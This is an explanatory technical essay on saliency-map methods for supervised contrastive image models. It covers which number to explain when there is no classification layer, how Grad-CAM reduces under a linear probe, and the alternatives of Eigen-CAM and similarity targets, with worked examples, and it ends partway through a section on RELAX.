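# Feature attribution for supervised contrastive models: what a saliency map explains when there is no classification layer

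## Contrastive training and what a saliency map needs

Feature attribution methods explain what a machine-learning model did with one input. They score each feature of the input by how much it contributed to some number the model computed. When the input is an image, the features are pixels or larger regions, and people usually display the scores as a coloured overlay called a saliency map or heatmap. A developer might use one to check whether a network that labels photographs of cows responds to the animal or to the grass under it.

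Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers, whose last layer has one output per class, so the number to explain is a class score, such as the score for "cow". A supervised contrastive model has no such layer. It turns an image into an embedding, a vector of perhaps 128 or 2,048 numbers, and its training arranges the vectors so that images with the same label lie close together and images with different labels lie apart. No entry of the vector stands for "cow", so drawing a saliency map requires choosing another number to explain. Researchers have tried training a small classifier on the embedding and explaining its scores, explaining how similar the embedding is to itself or to the embeddings of reference examples, and explaining the similarity of two inputs together.

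### Three ways to train on labels

The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. The network computes one score per class, and a function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, so that they become probabilities. For $n$ training images the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i^{\top} \log f(x_i),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the vector of probabilities for image $x_i$, and $y_i$ has a 1 at the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The product picks out the logarithm of the correct class's probability, so the loss rewards one thing only, probability on the right label. A probability of 0.99 there costs 0.01, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Each image contributes on its own. Each output coordinate also has a fixed meaning from the first training step, because the label determines which coordinate must rise.

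Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, built a loss out of comparisons instead. They take a batch of labelled images and make two randomly altered copies of each, by cropping or changing colours, for example. The network maps every copy $i$ to a vector $z_i$ of length 1. The inner product $z_i \cdot z_j$ then measures similarity: 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles, −1 for opposite ones. For a given copy, the anchor, let $P(i)$ be the other copies with the same label (the positives) and $A(i)$ all the other copies in the batch. The supervised contrastive loss is

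$$\mathcal{L}_{SCL} = \sum_i \frac{-1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}.$$

The fraction is again a softmax, now over the other images in the batch. It grows when the anchor is closer to the positive than to the other images, so the loss rewards closeness to the anchor's own class relative to the rest. The temperature $\tau$, which Khosla and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the nearest neighbours dominate the sum. Labels remove a problem with the older, self-supervised form of contrastive learning, in which the only positive is the other copy of the same image, so a picture of one cow pushes away pictures of all other cows. Averaging over positives outside the logarithm, as above, gave 78.7% accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection, while averaging inside it gave 67.4%. The best cross-entropy result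 with the same network and augmentation was 78.2%.

The triplet loss is older and simpler. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used it to train a face-recognition system at Google. Each term involves an anchor $x^a$, one positive $x^p$ (another picture of the same person) and one negative $x^n$ (a picture of somebody else):

$$\mathcal{L}_{TL} = \sum_i \max\left\{0,\; \|f(x_i^a)-f(x_i^p)\|^2 - \|f(x_i^a)-f(x_i^n)\|^2 + \alpha\right\}.$$

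The loss is zero once the negative's squared distance from the anchor exceeds the positive's by at least the margin $\alpha$ (0.2 in FaceNet). Most randomly chosen triplets meet this condition early and stop contributing, while the hardest negatives can make the model collapse and map every face to the same point. Schroff and colleagues therefore selected "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive but still within the margin.

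In a small example, three embeddings of length 1 lie in the plane: an anchor (0.8, 0.6), a positive (0.6, 0.8) and a negative (0.96, 0.28). The anchor's inner product is 0.96 with the positive and 0.936 with the negative. With $\tau = 0.1$, its contrastive term is $-\log\,[e^{9.6}/(e^{9.6}+e^{9.36})] = 0.580$. The squared distances are 0.08 and 0.128, so the triplet term is 0.08 − 0.128 + 0.2 = 0.152, and the negative is semi-hard. If the negative moves to (−0.6, 0.8), at right angles to the anchor, the contrastive term drops below 0.0001 and the triplet term drops to zero. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the inner product, so the two losses depend on the same quantities. Khosla and colleagues derive the triplet loss as the special case of their loss with one positive and one negative.

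### What remains after training

A contrastive network of the kind Khosla and colleagues describe has two parts during training, a backbone and a projection head. The backbone is usually a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image. It produces feature maps, a stack of coarse grids (called channels) that each record where in the image some pattern occurs. Averaging each grid to a single number gives the pooled feature vector. The projection head is a small network that shortens this vector, and the contrastive loss is computed on its output. A linear probe is a linear classifier that may be trained afterwards on the pooled features.

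| Part | Output | Trained with | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Feature maps, then a pooled vector (512 or 2,048 numbers in common networks) | Contrastive loss, by way of the projection head | Stays |
| Projection head | A vector of length 1, often with 128 entries | Contrastive loss | Usually thrown away |
| Linear probe | One score per class | Cross-entropy, with the backbone frozen | Added if somebody wants class predictions |

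Khosla and colleagues call the probe optional. They need it to compute accuracy, but a user can search for similar images or adapt the backbone to another task without it. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) also discard the projection head and train a separate linear classifier on the backbone's features. They do this for both contrastive losses, one of which is the triplet loss. Such a model's class scores therefore come from a classifier that was not trained with the contrastive loss.

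FaceNet applies the triplet loss directly to the 128-number embedding used after training, with no head to discard. The system judges that two photographs show the same person if the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold, and it names a person by finding the nearest neighbours among known faces. Its training set held about 8 million identities, so a conventional classification layer would have needed about 8 million outputs and would still have had none for people outside the training set.

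### The number to be explained

*Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "explanation target" for the single number whose value an attribution method distributes over the input features. The paper formally defines an attribution method as taking an input and a function that maps any input to one number, and returning one score per feature. For a classifier, the function is typically the probability of the predicted class. The function must return a single number because of how attribution methods compute their scores. Below, $F(x)$ is the target for image $x$.

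**Input gradients.** *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. Near a given image, a linear function can approximate a nonlinear deep network, and its weights are the derivatives $\partial F/\partial x_i$. The map shows the largest absolute derivative across each pixel's colour channels. Computing it takes one backward pass. An embedding cannot serve as $F$ because it is a vector, which has no single derivative with respect to a pixel.

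**Integrated Gradients.** A derivative describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the image, and this can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, and the input gradient gives $x$ no credit for an output that depends on nothing else. Their method starts from a baseline input $x'$, for images usually a black one, and averages the derivative along the straight line from there to the actual input:

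$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + t(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so $x$ receives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, computing the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

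**RISE.** The method of Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, needs no access to the inside of the model. It draws random coarse grids of open and closed cells, enlarges them into soft-edged masks $M_1,\dots,M_N$, dims the image with each mask in turn and records $F$. The score of pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{k=1}^{N} F(x \odot M_k)\,M_k(\lambda),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Pixels score high if the target tends to be high when they are visible. The price is computing time: *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), for instance, used 4,000 masks drawn on 8×8 grids, which means 4,000 runs of the network for one map.

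**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the feature maps of a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th channel. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the target over all $Z$ positions of that channel, uses the result as the channel's weight, and adds up the weighted channels:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

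ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map keeps only regions that increase the target. The map is coarse (14×14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues studied), and software enlarges it to fit the image. They use the class score before the softmax as the target, but note that any differentiable activation would work. The method can therefore be applied to embeddings, though their remark doesn't help in choosing the activation.

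**Eigen-CAM.** *Eigen-CAM* (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) proposes a method that, unlike the others, has no target. It arranges the feature maps as a matrix with one row per image position and one column per channel, finds the first principal component (roughly, the mixture of channels that accounts for most of the activity), and displays how strongly each position expresses it. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin count it as an advantage that the map does not suffer when the classifier is wrong. In one of their examples, a network gave "dogsled" a probability of 0.543 and "collie" only 0.133, and Eigen-CAM still picked out the collie. But the map therefore cannot explain why the network preferred "dogsled". *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) notes that Eigen-CAM does not reflect contribution to the class prediction. It shows where the backbone responds strongly,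 but not whether any later decision uses those responses. Because it has no target, it can be applied to a contrastive model unchanged, but it does not explain any particular output.

### Why one coordinate of the embedding will not do

The simplest substitute for a class score would be one entry of the embedding, which is a single number and so would work with every method above. Lin and colleagues object that the meaning of individual entries is generally unknown, so a map of what raises one of them is uninformative. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, add that there is no principled way to choose between the entries. Both papers mainly address models trained without labels. For contrastive losses, the geometry of the embedding gives a stronger argument against using a single entry.

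Both losses depend on the embeddings only through inner products or distances. If one rotates all the embeddings together about the origin, every inner product and every distance stays as it was, and so does the loss. The coordinates, however, all change. Take the three vectors from before and turn them clockwise by about 37 degrees, which sends $(x, y)$ to $(0.8x + 0.6y,\; -0.6x + 0.8y)$:

| | Before | After |
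|---|---|---|
| Anchor | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) |
| Positive | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.96, 0.28) |
| Negative | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.936, −0.352) |
| Anchor · positive | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Anchor · negative | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Contrastive term ($\tau = 0.1$) | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| Triplet term ($\alpha = 0.2$) | 0.152 | 0.152 |

The rotation can erase a saliency map. A unit vector in the plane is determined by its angle $\theta$, and its first coordinate is $\cos\theta$. If brightening a pixel changes the angle at a rate $g$, which differs from pixel to pixel, the first coordinate changes at the rate $-g\sin\theta$. For the anchor this is $-0.6g$ before the rotation and 0 after it. The input-gradient map for the first coordinate therefore shows the pattern of $g$ in the first model and is blank in the second, although both models arrange all images in the same way and return the same nearest neighbours.

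The rotated model can be built as a real network. The last layer of a projection head is linear, so multiplying its weights by the rotation gives another network with the same design and the same loss. Which of these equivalent networks a training run reaches depends on factors such as its random starting weights. Some optimisers may favour certain axes, but the loss is the same whichever axes are used. With cross-entropy, rotating a classifier's outputs changes the loss, because the score for "cow" is no longer in the coordinate where the label requires it. Rotation does preserve inner products between embeddings. Crabbé and van der Schaar, whose substitute target is an inner product, prove that this target is invariant under symmetries of this kind.

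The rotation argument applies to the output on which the loss acts, but it does not carry over directly to the backbone's pooled features. In FaceNet the loss acts on the embedding people use, whereas in the design of Khosla and colleagues it acts on the projection output, which is discarded. As Lin and colleagues mention, a ResNet, the most common backbone in these studies, produces only non-negative features because its last step is a ReLU. A rotation would generally create negative entries, like the −0.352 in the table, which a ReLU cannot output. The channels can still be reordered, but a channel that moves from place 17 to place 40 keeps its content. A backbone channel could therefore stand for something stable, such as a texture or the shape of an ear. The objection from rotation does not apply to these channels, but the objection from unknown meaning still does, because nobody knows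 in advance what a channel stands for.

### Testing a map against the model

A saliency map for a chosen target is faithful if it agrees with what drives the model's output, whether or not it looks sensible. Petsiuk and colleagues consider a photograph of a car on a road. If the network recognises the car by the road, a map that highlights the road is correct, but an evaluation that rewards maps for staying inside the car's outline will give it a lower score. Since nobody has a list of the true causes to compare a map with, most tests alter the image and measure how the output changes.

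Pixel flipping, also called the deletion test, removes pixels in steps, starting with those the map scores highest, and computes the target again after each step. It then measures the area under the curve of the target against the share of pixels removed. If the map ranks the pixels that matter highest, the target falls quickly and the area is small. Insertion starts with an empty or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good. Here are invented values for two maps of the same image, with five steps each.

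| Share of pixels removed or added | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.515 |
| Insertion, map A | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.665 |

The area is the step width times the sum of the six values, with the first and last counted half. For map A's deletion curve, this gives 0.2 × (0.45 + 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.025) = 0.275. By this test, map A is the more faithful of the two.

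Some papers plot the drop in score instead of the remaining score, so a higher area is better. For map A, the drop is 0, 0.40, 0.65, 0.80, 0.85, 0.85, and the area under the curve is 0.625. Arrighi and colleagues give a formula for the drop, but they describe plotting the remaining prediction and call a lower area more faithful. Their results make sense only if the curve shows the remaining prediction.

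"Removing" a pixel also needs a definition, since something has to replace it. Petsiuk and colleagues paint deleted pixels in a constant colour, because a good classifier fills in small blurred patches from their surroundings. For insertion they start from a blurred image, because a classifier may mistake an oval window on a plain background for a balloon. Lin and colleagues use blur for deletion. Sundararajan and colleagues distrust the whole procedure, since the score may fall simply because the damaged image is unlike anything the network was trained on. For an embedding model, the vertical axis of the curve also needs a single number, just as the map did. Lin and colleagues report two versions, one with a similarity score and one with the class probability from a classifier on top of the embedding.

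The weight-randomisation test, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), replaces the model's learned weights with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and compares the new map with the original. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the model learned. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that guided backpropagation, a modified input gradient, fails in this way, and treats passing the test as a minimum requirement for any method.

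### Three meanings of "contrastive"

The literature uses "contrastive" and "contrastivity" for three unrelated things. Contrastive learning is the training method described above, in which the contrast is between images in a batch. A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", for instance why the model found this animal similar to dogs rather than to cats. Lin and colleagues take the idea from work on human explanation by Lipton and Miller, and call Q the foil. Such an explanation can be given for any model, including an ordinary cross-entropy classifier. Contrastivity is how much a saliency map changes when one explains a different class for the same image. A model trained entirely by contrastive learning can still yield nearly the same map for "dog" as for "cat", in which case its maps have low contrastivity.

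## The view that a classifier should be added and its class scores explained

People who train a contrastive model on labelled photographs often want it to label new ones. To do this, they have to add a classifier, whose class scores then determine the system's output. A user who asks why a photograph got the label "cow" is asking about the score for "cow", so on this view no new explanation target is needed.

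The classifier is usually a linear probe, which adds very little to the model. With 512 pooled features and ten classes, it has 5,120 weights and ten constants, while a ResNet-18 backbone has about 11 million weights. The probe only computes weighted sums of the features, so any classes it separates were already separable by flat boundaries in the backbone's features. It is also standard to train the encoder first and then the classifier. Khalid Salama does this in a worked example of Khosla and colleagues' method for Keras, a neural-network library, freezing the encoder before training the classifier.

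Once there is a class score, input gradients, Integrated Gradients, RISE and Grad-CAM all work as they would on any classifier, and pixel flipping can plot how the score changes as pixels are altered. A developer can compute the "horse" map for a photograph that the model labelled "cow". Researchers can also compare a contrastive network with a cross-entropy network by explaining class scores in both, which is why Arrighi and colleagues add a probe.

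### From contrastive training to a heatmap

Arrighi and colleagues work with two collections of photographs. CIFAR10 has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and they train a ResNet-18 on it. ImageNet-S50 has 66,865 images in 50 classes, which they use at 224 by 224 pixels with the larger ResNet-50. Each contrastive model goes through these steps:

1. Train the backbone and a projection head together, from random weights, with the supervised contrastive loss or the triplet loss. The head has two fully connected layers and outputs 128 numbers scaled to length 1. This stage takes 500 passes through the training data for CIFAR10 and 160 for ImageNet-S50.
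2. Discard the projection head.
3. Freeze the backbone, so that its weights no longer change.
4. Train a linear classifier on the pooled features for 100 passes, using the labels.
5. Run a test image through the backbone and the classifier, and take the class with the highest score.
6. Compute the derivative of that score, before the softmax, with respect to the feature maps of the last convolutional block.
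7. Apply the Grad-CAM formula, enlarge the result to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

The sixth step works even though the backbone and the classifier were trained separately, because both are differentiable and the chain rule doesn't depend on how the weights were obtained. In the fifth step, Arrighi and colleagues use the predicted class even if it is wrong, because they want to explain the model's decision. If the model classifies a cow as a horse, the map shows what supported "horse".

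### What Grad-CAM becomes with a linear probe

Grad-CAM can handle complicated networks between the feature maps and the class score, but here there are only an average and a weighted sum. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ the number of positions, $w^c_k$ the probe's weight for channel $k$ and class $c$, and $b_c$ the constant for that class. The class score is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}.$$

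Its derivative with respect to one entry of one feature map is

$$\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z},$$

which is the same at every position and for every image. Averaging it over the positions changes nothing, so the channel's weight in Grad-CAM is $\alpha_k = w^c_k/Z$ and the map is

$$\text{map}_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^c_k A^k\Big).$$

Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by the probe's weight for the class, adds the results, and keeps the positive part. It needs no backward pass because the weights can be taken directly from the probe.

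Papers differ in the constant factor they use. Selvaraju and colleagues give the channel weight in this case as $w^c_k$, without the $Z$, and Arrighi and colleagues also divide the sum by 512, the number of channels they state for both networks. (A standard ResNet-50 has 2,048.) These differences don't affect the final map, because rescaling it to the range from 0 to 1 removes any positive constant factor.

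The formula is the same as that of Class Activation Mapping (CAM), apart from the ReLU and the constant. CAM is an earlier method by Zhou and colleagues that works only for networks ending in average pooling and one linear layer. Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to remove this restriction. Using CAM on VGG-16, which ends in several fully connected layers, required changing the network's structure and retraining it, and its ImageNet error rate rose from 30.38% to 33.40%. A ResNet backbone with a linear probe already has the form CAM requires.

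The linear probe also gives the map a firmer basis than Grad-CAM usually has. Before the ReLU, the map's values sum to exactly $s_c - b_c$, the class score minus its bias, so the map fully divides this quantity among the positions of the last feature map. Arrighi and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as a heuristic without solid theoretical backing, which is fair for a network with further nonlinear layers after the feature maps.

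A small example has two channels of 2 by 2 positions. The probe's weights are (2, −1) for "cow" and (−1, 1) for "horse", and both constants are zero.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | "Cow", before ReLU | "Cow" map | "Horse", before ReLU | "Horse" map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
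| Bottom right | 0 | 8 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The top-left entry for "cow" is (2 × 8 − 1 × 0)/4 = 4. The channel averages are 3 and 4, so the score for "cow" is 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 and the score for "horse" is −3 + 4 = 1. The model therefore predicts "cow". The columns before the ReLU add up to these scores. The two maps highlight opposite halves of the image, although both are computed from the same feature maps.

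The ReLU removes negative contributions from the map. The "cow" map adds up to 5, but the score is only 2, because the map leaves out the bottom row's contribution of −3. Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU because they are looking for regions that support the class, and they found that maps without it located objects less well. But a viewer can't tell from the finished heatmap whether a dark region was irrelevant or counted against the class.

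The division is also exact only for positions in the feature map. A late convolutional layer computes each position from a patch of the image much larger than its cell in the heatmap. The value of 4 at the top left belongs to a feature detected there, but some of the pixels that triggered that feature may lie outside the cell.

With class scores one can also ask why the model chose "cow" rather than "horse". The difference between the two scores is a single number, so it can serve as the explanation target, and its channel weights are the differences between the two sets of probe weights, here (3, −2). Before the ReLU the four positions then receive 6, 1, −2 and −4, which add up to 1, the margin by which "cow" won. Explaining the softmax probability of "cow" instead of its score leads to the same picture when there are only two classes. The derivative of the probability weights each channel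 by

$$\frac{p_c}{Z}\Big(w^c_k - \sum_{c'} p_{c'}\,w^{c'}_k\Big),$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. For two classes this is proportional to the difference between their weights. With more classes, the comparison is with an average of all of them, in which the likely ones count most. "Explaining the class" can thus mean at least two things even after the probe is in place, and Arrighi and colleagues chose the score before the softmax.

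### The projection head is not on the path

The derivation uses the feature maps, the pooling and the probe, but not the projection head, even though the contrastive loss was computed on the head's output. Suppose the first layer of the head gave one channel a weight of zero. Changing that channel would not change the loss, so the channel would play no part in bringing cows close to other cows in the head's output space. The probe could still give the channel a large weight if it helped predict the class, and the "cow" map would then highlight the places where the channel was active. A real projection head is unlikely to ignore a channel completely, but the head and the probe were fitted to different losses, so they may give large weights to different channels.

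A defender of the probe can answer that the projection head is discarded after training, so a map that took it into account would explain a part the finished system doesn't have. This seems right for a system that classifies images. But the map explains a decision of the backbone and the probe together, so someone who wants to know why the contrastive loss placed two images close together learns little from it.

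An ordinary ResNet trained with cross-entropy also ends in average pooling and one linear layer, so its Grad-CAM map has exactly the same formula. This lets Arrighi and colleagues use the same layer and the same method to compare every loss. However, cross-entropy trains the feature maps and the weights together from the first step, so each adapts to the other, whereas the contrastive models' features are fixed before the probe's weights are trained. A difference between two such maps may therefore come from the features or from the weights, which also depend on how the probe was trained.

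### Eigen-CAM as a map without a class

Eigen-CAM produces a saliency map without the probe. It needs no class score because it displays only the strongest mixture of channels in the feature maps. The formulas given by Bany Muhammad and Yeasin and by Arrighi and colleagues differ only by a constant factor.

In the example above, the strongest mixture weighs channel 1 by about 0.53 and channel 2 by about 0.85. The four positions then receive these values:

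| Position | Eigen-CAM | "Cow" map |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4.2 | 4 |
| Top right | 5.5 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 3.4 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 6.8 | 0 |

The Eigen-CAM map is brightest at the bottom right, the position that counted most against the predicted class. The calculation is correct, but channel 2 is the more active channel, and Eigen-CAM does not use the probe's negative weight on that channel for "cow". Arrighi and colleagues cite Bany Muhammad and Yeasin as saying that Eigen-CAM's attributions closely match features connected to the predicted class. This may often be true, since a trained backbone tends to respond to objects, but the method doesn't guarantee it. In Bany Muhammad and Yeasin's dogsled photograph, the map highlighted the collie, which was not the predicted class.

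Their experiment with adversarial examples shows the same property. They altered photographs imperceptibly with DeepFool, an attack that searches for small changes that make a classifier switch classes. In the two examples they print, the Grad-CAM maps changed along with the prediction, while the Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost identical and still covered the object. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin count this stability as robustness, which is correct for finding objects, but it makes the map a weak explanation of the output because the map doesn't show why the output changed.

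Bany Muhammad and Yeasin also report that Eigen-CAM locates objects better than Grad-CAM. On ImageNet, its localisation error was 47.67% against 56.51% with VGG-16, and 55.26% against 64.84% with ResNet-101. These figures should be compared with caution, because they scored the older methods only on images that the network had classified correctly, but scored Eigen-CAM on all images. They also list plain CAM at 48.34% for ResNet-101, better than either method. ResNet-101 ends in average pooling and a linear layer, so CAM and Grad-CAM should give nearly the same map for it, yet their errors differ by 16.5 percentage points. Differences in the layer used, the threshold or the processing must account for much of that gap, and could account for part of Eigen-CAM's lead.

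Eigen-CAM is useful to Arrighi and colleagues because it runs on every model without adaptation. It doesn't use the added classifier, so the classifier cannot have caused any difference between the Eigen-CAM maps of a contrastive and a cross-entropy network. This makes Eigen-CAM a reasonable control for properties measured on the map alone, such as how compact it is or how much it changes when noise is added to the image. It controls less well for faithfulness, because pixel flipping still records the class score as pixels are removed, and in a contrastive model that score comes from the added classifier. Eigen-CAM also produces only one map per image, so nobody can test whether its map changes from class to class.

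### ExCon and masks made during training

The combination of Grad-CAM, a linear classifier and a contrastive model predates the 2026 comparison. Arrighi and colleagues credit it to Zhang and colleagues, whose *ExCon* (2021) uses the maps for training as well as explanation. *ExCon* starts from a weakness of random augmentation. Contrastive training treats altered copies of an image as examples of the same thing, but an alteration can remove the content that justified the label. A random crop from a photograph of a cow may contain only grass, and the loss will still pull its representation towards those of other cow images.

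ExCon uses saliency maps to choose which parts of an image to keep in an augmented copy. During training, Grad-CAM scores the regions of the image, a mask covers those with low scores, and the masked image becomes another view for the contrastive loss. The masking is meant to ensure that every such view still shows the part of the image that matters for its class. Since Grad-CAM needs a class score, ExCon needs a classifier while the backbone is still learning, whereas Arrighi and colleagues add one only at the end of their procedure.

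According to Arrighi and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues report that models trained in this way have more faithful maps. However, a higher faithfulness score does not necessarily mean the maps are better. Most tests of faithfulness hide parts of the image, and the ExCon models were trained throughout on partly hidden images. An ordinary contrastive model was not, so its output may fall simply because a mostly blank picture is unlike its training data. Comparing the models on random masks of the same size would help to separate the two explanations. If the ExCon models' output also fell less on random masks, their training on masked images would account for at least part of their advantage.

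*ExCon: Explanation-driven Supervised Contrastive Learning for Image Classification* studies supervised contrastive learning, although Arrighi and colleagues describe it as a study of self-supervised contrastive learning that did not target supervised methods. *ExCon* had already computed class-specific explanations of supervised contrastive models through an added linear classifier, so the framework for such explanations that Arrighi and colleagues list as one of their two contributions is less new than their description suggests. Their other contribution, a comparison of three losses on several properties of the maps, is unaffected.

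### Models without a list of classes

The case for the probe assumes that the model will be used to classify. A system that searches for similar photographs never computes a class score, and neither does FaceNet. One could still train a probe on such a model, but the probe's maps would explain decisions that the system never makes. For general feature extractors, *DiffCAM* (2025) builds its maps from the differences between an image and a chosen reference group, without using any prediction. Arrighi and colleagues themselves plan to look for explanations within the backbone's embeddings that would not require an extra classification layer.

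## The view that the embedding should be explained by its similarity to other examples

Advocates of similarity targets treat photograph search and face recognition, which need no class scores, as the normal uses of a contrastive model. Because the model outputs a point in an embedding space, they want to explain how similar that point is to the embeddings of other examples. This requires no extra training and also works for a person or an animal that the training labels didn't cover, as long as a few pictures of them are available.

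Measuring similarity requires something to compare the image with. Crabbé and van der Schaar compare an altered image with the original, while Lin and colleagues compare it with examples the user picks.

### Similarity to the unaltered image

Crabbé and van der Schaar start from classifiers to derive their method, label-free feature importance. People usually explain only the most probable class, but one could compute a map for every class and add them up, weighting each by its class's probability. With 1,000 classes this would take 1,000 maps. Many attribution methods are linear, though, so the map for a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of their maps. With these methods, a single map of the weighted sum of the class outputs gives the same result.

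Nothing in this calculation requires the outputs to be probabilities. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore apply it to an embedding and weight each coordinate by its own value. If $x$ is the original image and $\tilde{x}$ an altered version of it, the explanation target is

$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, f_j(\tilde{x}) = \langle f(x), f(\tilde{x}) \rangle.$$

The first factor in the inner product stays fixed while the attribution method varies $\tilde{x}$. If hiding a dog's muzzle makes the inner product fall sharply, the muzzle strongly influenced the image's embedding. Embedding coordinates that are zero for the original image contribute nothing to the inner product, and the most active coordinates get the most weight.

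The target keeps the completeness property of methods such as Integrated Gradients. The target's value for the unaltered image is the inner product of $f(x)$ with itself, so the scores $b_i$ satisfy

$$\sum_i b_i = \|f(x)\|^2 - b_0,$$

where $b_0$ is the inner product of $f(x)$ with the baseline's embedding. For an image at (3, 4) and a black baseline image at (1, 0), the scores add up to 25 − 3 = 22. A contrastive projection head outputs vectors of length 1, so there the sum is 1 minus the similarity between the image and the baseline.

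Rotations don't affect the target either. If $T$ is a rotation of the embedding space, then $\langle Tf(x), Tf(\tilde{x})\rangle = \langle f(x), f(\tilde{x})\rangle$ for every $\tilde{x}$. The function being explained is the same before and after the rotation, so an attribution method must return the same map. The same proof applies to reflections and reorderings of the axes.

Grad-CAM takes a simple form with this target. Let $z_k$ be the average of channel $k$ in the original image. The derivative of the inner product with respect to that channel's average is $z_k$ itself, so

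$$\text{map} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k z_k A^k.$$

Each channel's weight is its own average activity, whereas a linear probe would supply the weight for a class. In the earlier two-channel example for "cow" and "horse", the averages were 3 and 4. The four positions receive 6 (top left), 7 (top right), 4 (bottom left) and 8 (bottom right), which sum to 25, the squared norm. Eigen-CAM ranked the positions in the same order, with the bottom-right region highest, even though it counted most against "cow". That region strongly affected where the image was placed in the embedding space, but a user who wants to know what makes the animal look like a cow could easily misread the map.

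Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their method on a handwritten-digit model, a heartbeat model and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10 with SimCLR, a self-supervised contrastive method. They masked the highest-scoring features and measured how far the embedding moved. Masking the first few features moved it sharply, and the embedding always moved farther than it did after random masking. Integrated Gradients did best on all three models. Distance from the original embedding is nearly the same quantity as the attribution target, so these results show that the methods find features that affect the target, but not that the target is worth explaining.

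They also used the maps to compare encoders that share no classes. On handwritten digits, they trained a classifier and three autoencoders (networks that reconstruct an image, here from a clean, noisy or partly erased copy). The maps of two autoencoders had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.39, and the classifier's maps had a correlation of 0.32 to 0.44 with an autoencoder's. By this measure, training with labels changed what the encoder used about as much as switching from one unlabelled task to another.

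Summing over coordinates would be a mistake if each coordinate had a clear meaning. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this on disentangled autoencoders, whose training encourages each coordinate to capture one factor, such as the size of a shape. They trained 120 of these models on each of two image collections. Even in the models they selected for the most distinct saliency maps, some coordinates responded to one image but not to a very similar one, so summing seems to lose little.

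### Cosine similarity and random masks

Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, also compare an image with itself, but with cosine similarity, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of the two vectors. They draw masks in the same way as RISE and score pixel $(i,j)$ by

$$\bar{R}_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s(h, \bar{h}_n)\, M_{ij}(n),$$

where $h$ is the embedding of the image, $\bar{h}_n$ the embedding under mask $n$, $s$ their cosine similarity and $M_{ij}(n)$ the visibility of the pixel.

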